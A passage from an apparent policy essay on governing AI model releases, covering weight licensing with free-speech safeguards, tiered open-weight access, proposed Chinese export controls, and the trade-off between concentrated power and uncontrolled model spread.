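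Anthropic also wants binding rules for all leading developers and a "durable, transparent process" for government decisions about releases. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any American system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. US courts have long required film censors to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. Similar requirements for AI would have given Fable 5's users a deadline for the government's decision.

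Funders need less authority than those who restrict publication because funders do not forbid anything. A foundation can pay for a better fraud detector without asking anyone. But if it pays for research from which attackers might learn something important, it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. The need for outside approval should grow with the harm a mistake could do to others.

### Tiered release of open-weight models

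Deciding who may use a model is harder when people want to download it. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release models as openly as their demonstrated safety allows. Most models would remain available to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download its weights, much as approved scientists obtain medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds and tests.

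The verified download is the weakest part of this proposal, because each approved researcher receives a copy that the developer cannot recall. Contracts offer limited protection: Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. A sandbox prevents this, although someone has to pay for it and run it. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access.

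Tiers also depend on other developers using similar thresholds. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic had judged its Opus 4 model potentially dangerous in areas such as biological weapons, while DeepSeek openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Still, national rules can move the unilateralist's curse from laboratories to governments, because the most permissive country then decides what everyone can download.

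Companies may need a reason to join such a system. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests giving leading American laboratories an exemption from competition law, which they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had judged the risks. The institute mainly wants to compete with Chinese models, and it concedes that few models may be both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish. A schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass a model by its release date, so they would need to be able to fail it without penalty.

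China may introduce its own restrictions. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the government published draft export controls on advanced AI in October 2026 and invited comments until 15 November. The proposed thresholds include $10^{26}$ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten models. Foreigners could still use some AI services through websites and apps.

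If China adopted these rules, an American restriction might stay effective longer, because attackers would have fewer strong open-weight alternatives. But the thresholds are based on size and performance, which are poor measures of danger. A small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below them, and a fraudster could still use a large model through a website.

### Concentrated power and uncontrolled spread

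People who fear concentrated power can point to the evening of 12 June, when one government's order could take a working tool away from a user in any country. Someone who had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) describes a July letter arguing that downloadable models widen access and give users more control. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, said more than 270 organisations had signed it by early August.

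Open weights give users only limited independence. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke's column on China's draft rules, argues that Beijing is not stopping the supply now but is making clear that it can. A start-up keeps the model it has downloaded but still depends on a foreign company and its government for the next one.

People who fear uncontrolled spread have the stronger argument when a single release could do great and lasting harm. A legislature can, at least in principle, take power away from a company that abuses it, but it cannot delete every copy of a published model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

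This asymmetry does not justify restricting every powerful model, because concentrated power can also become hard to reverse if the companies and officials who hold it write the rules. Dependence on a few companies is probably the greater danger when a model writes better advertisements or slightly better phishing emails. A temporary concentration of power seems the lesser risk if a model could help a small group make a pandemic virus and no vaccine is ready.

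The decision-maker can limit that power with an expiry date, published reasons and an exemption for vetted defenders. A June order with these features would have given officials the same time to investigate the Amazon report while letting the defenders using Mythos 5 keep looking for flaws.
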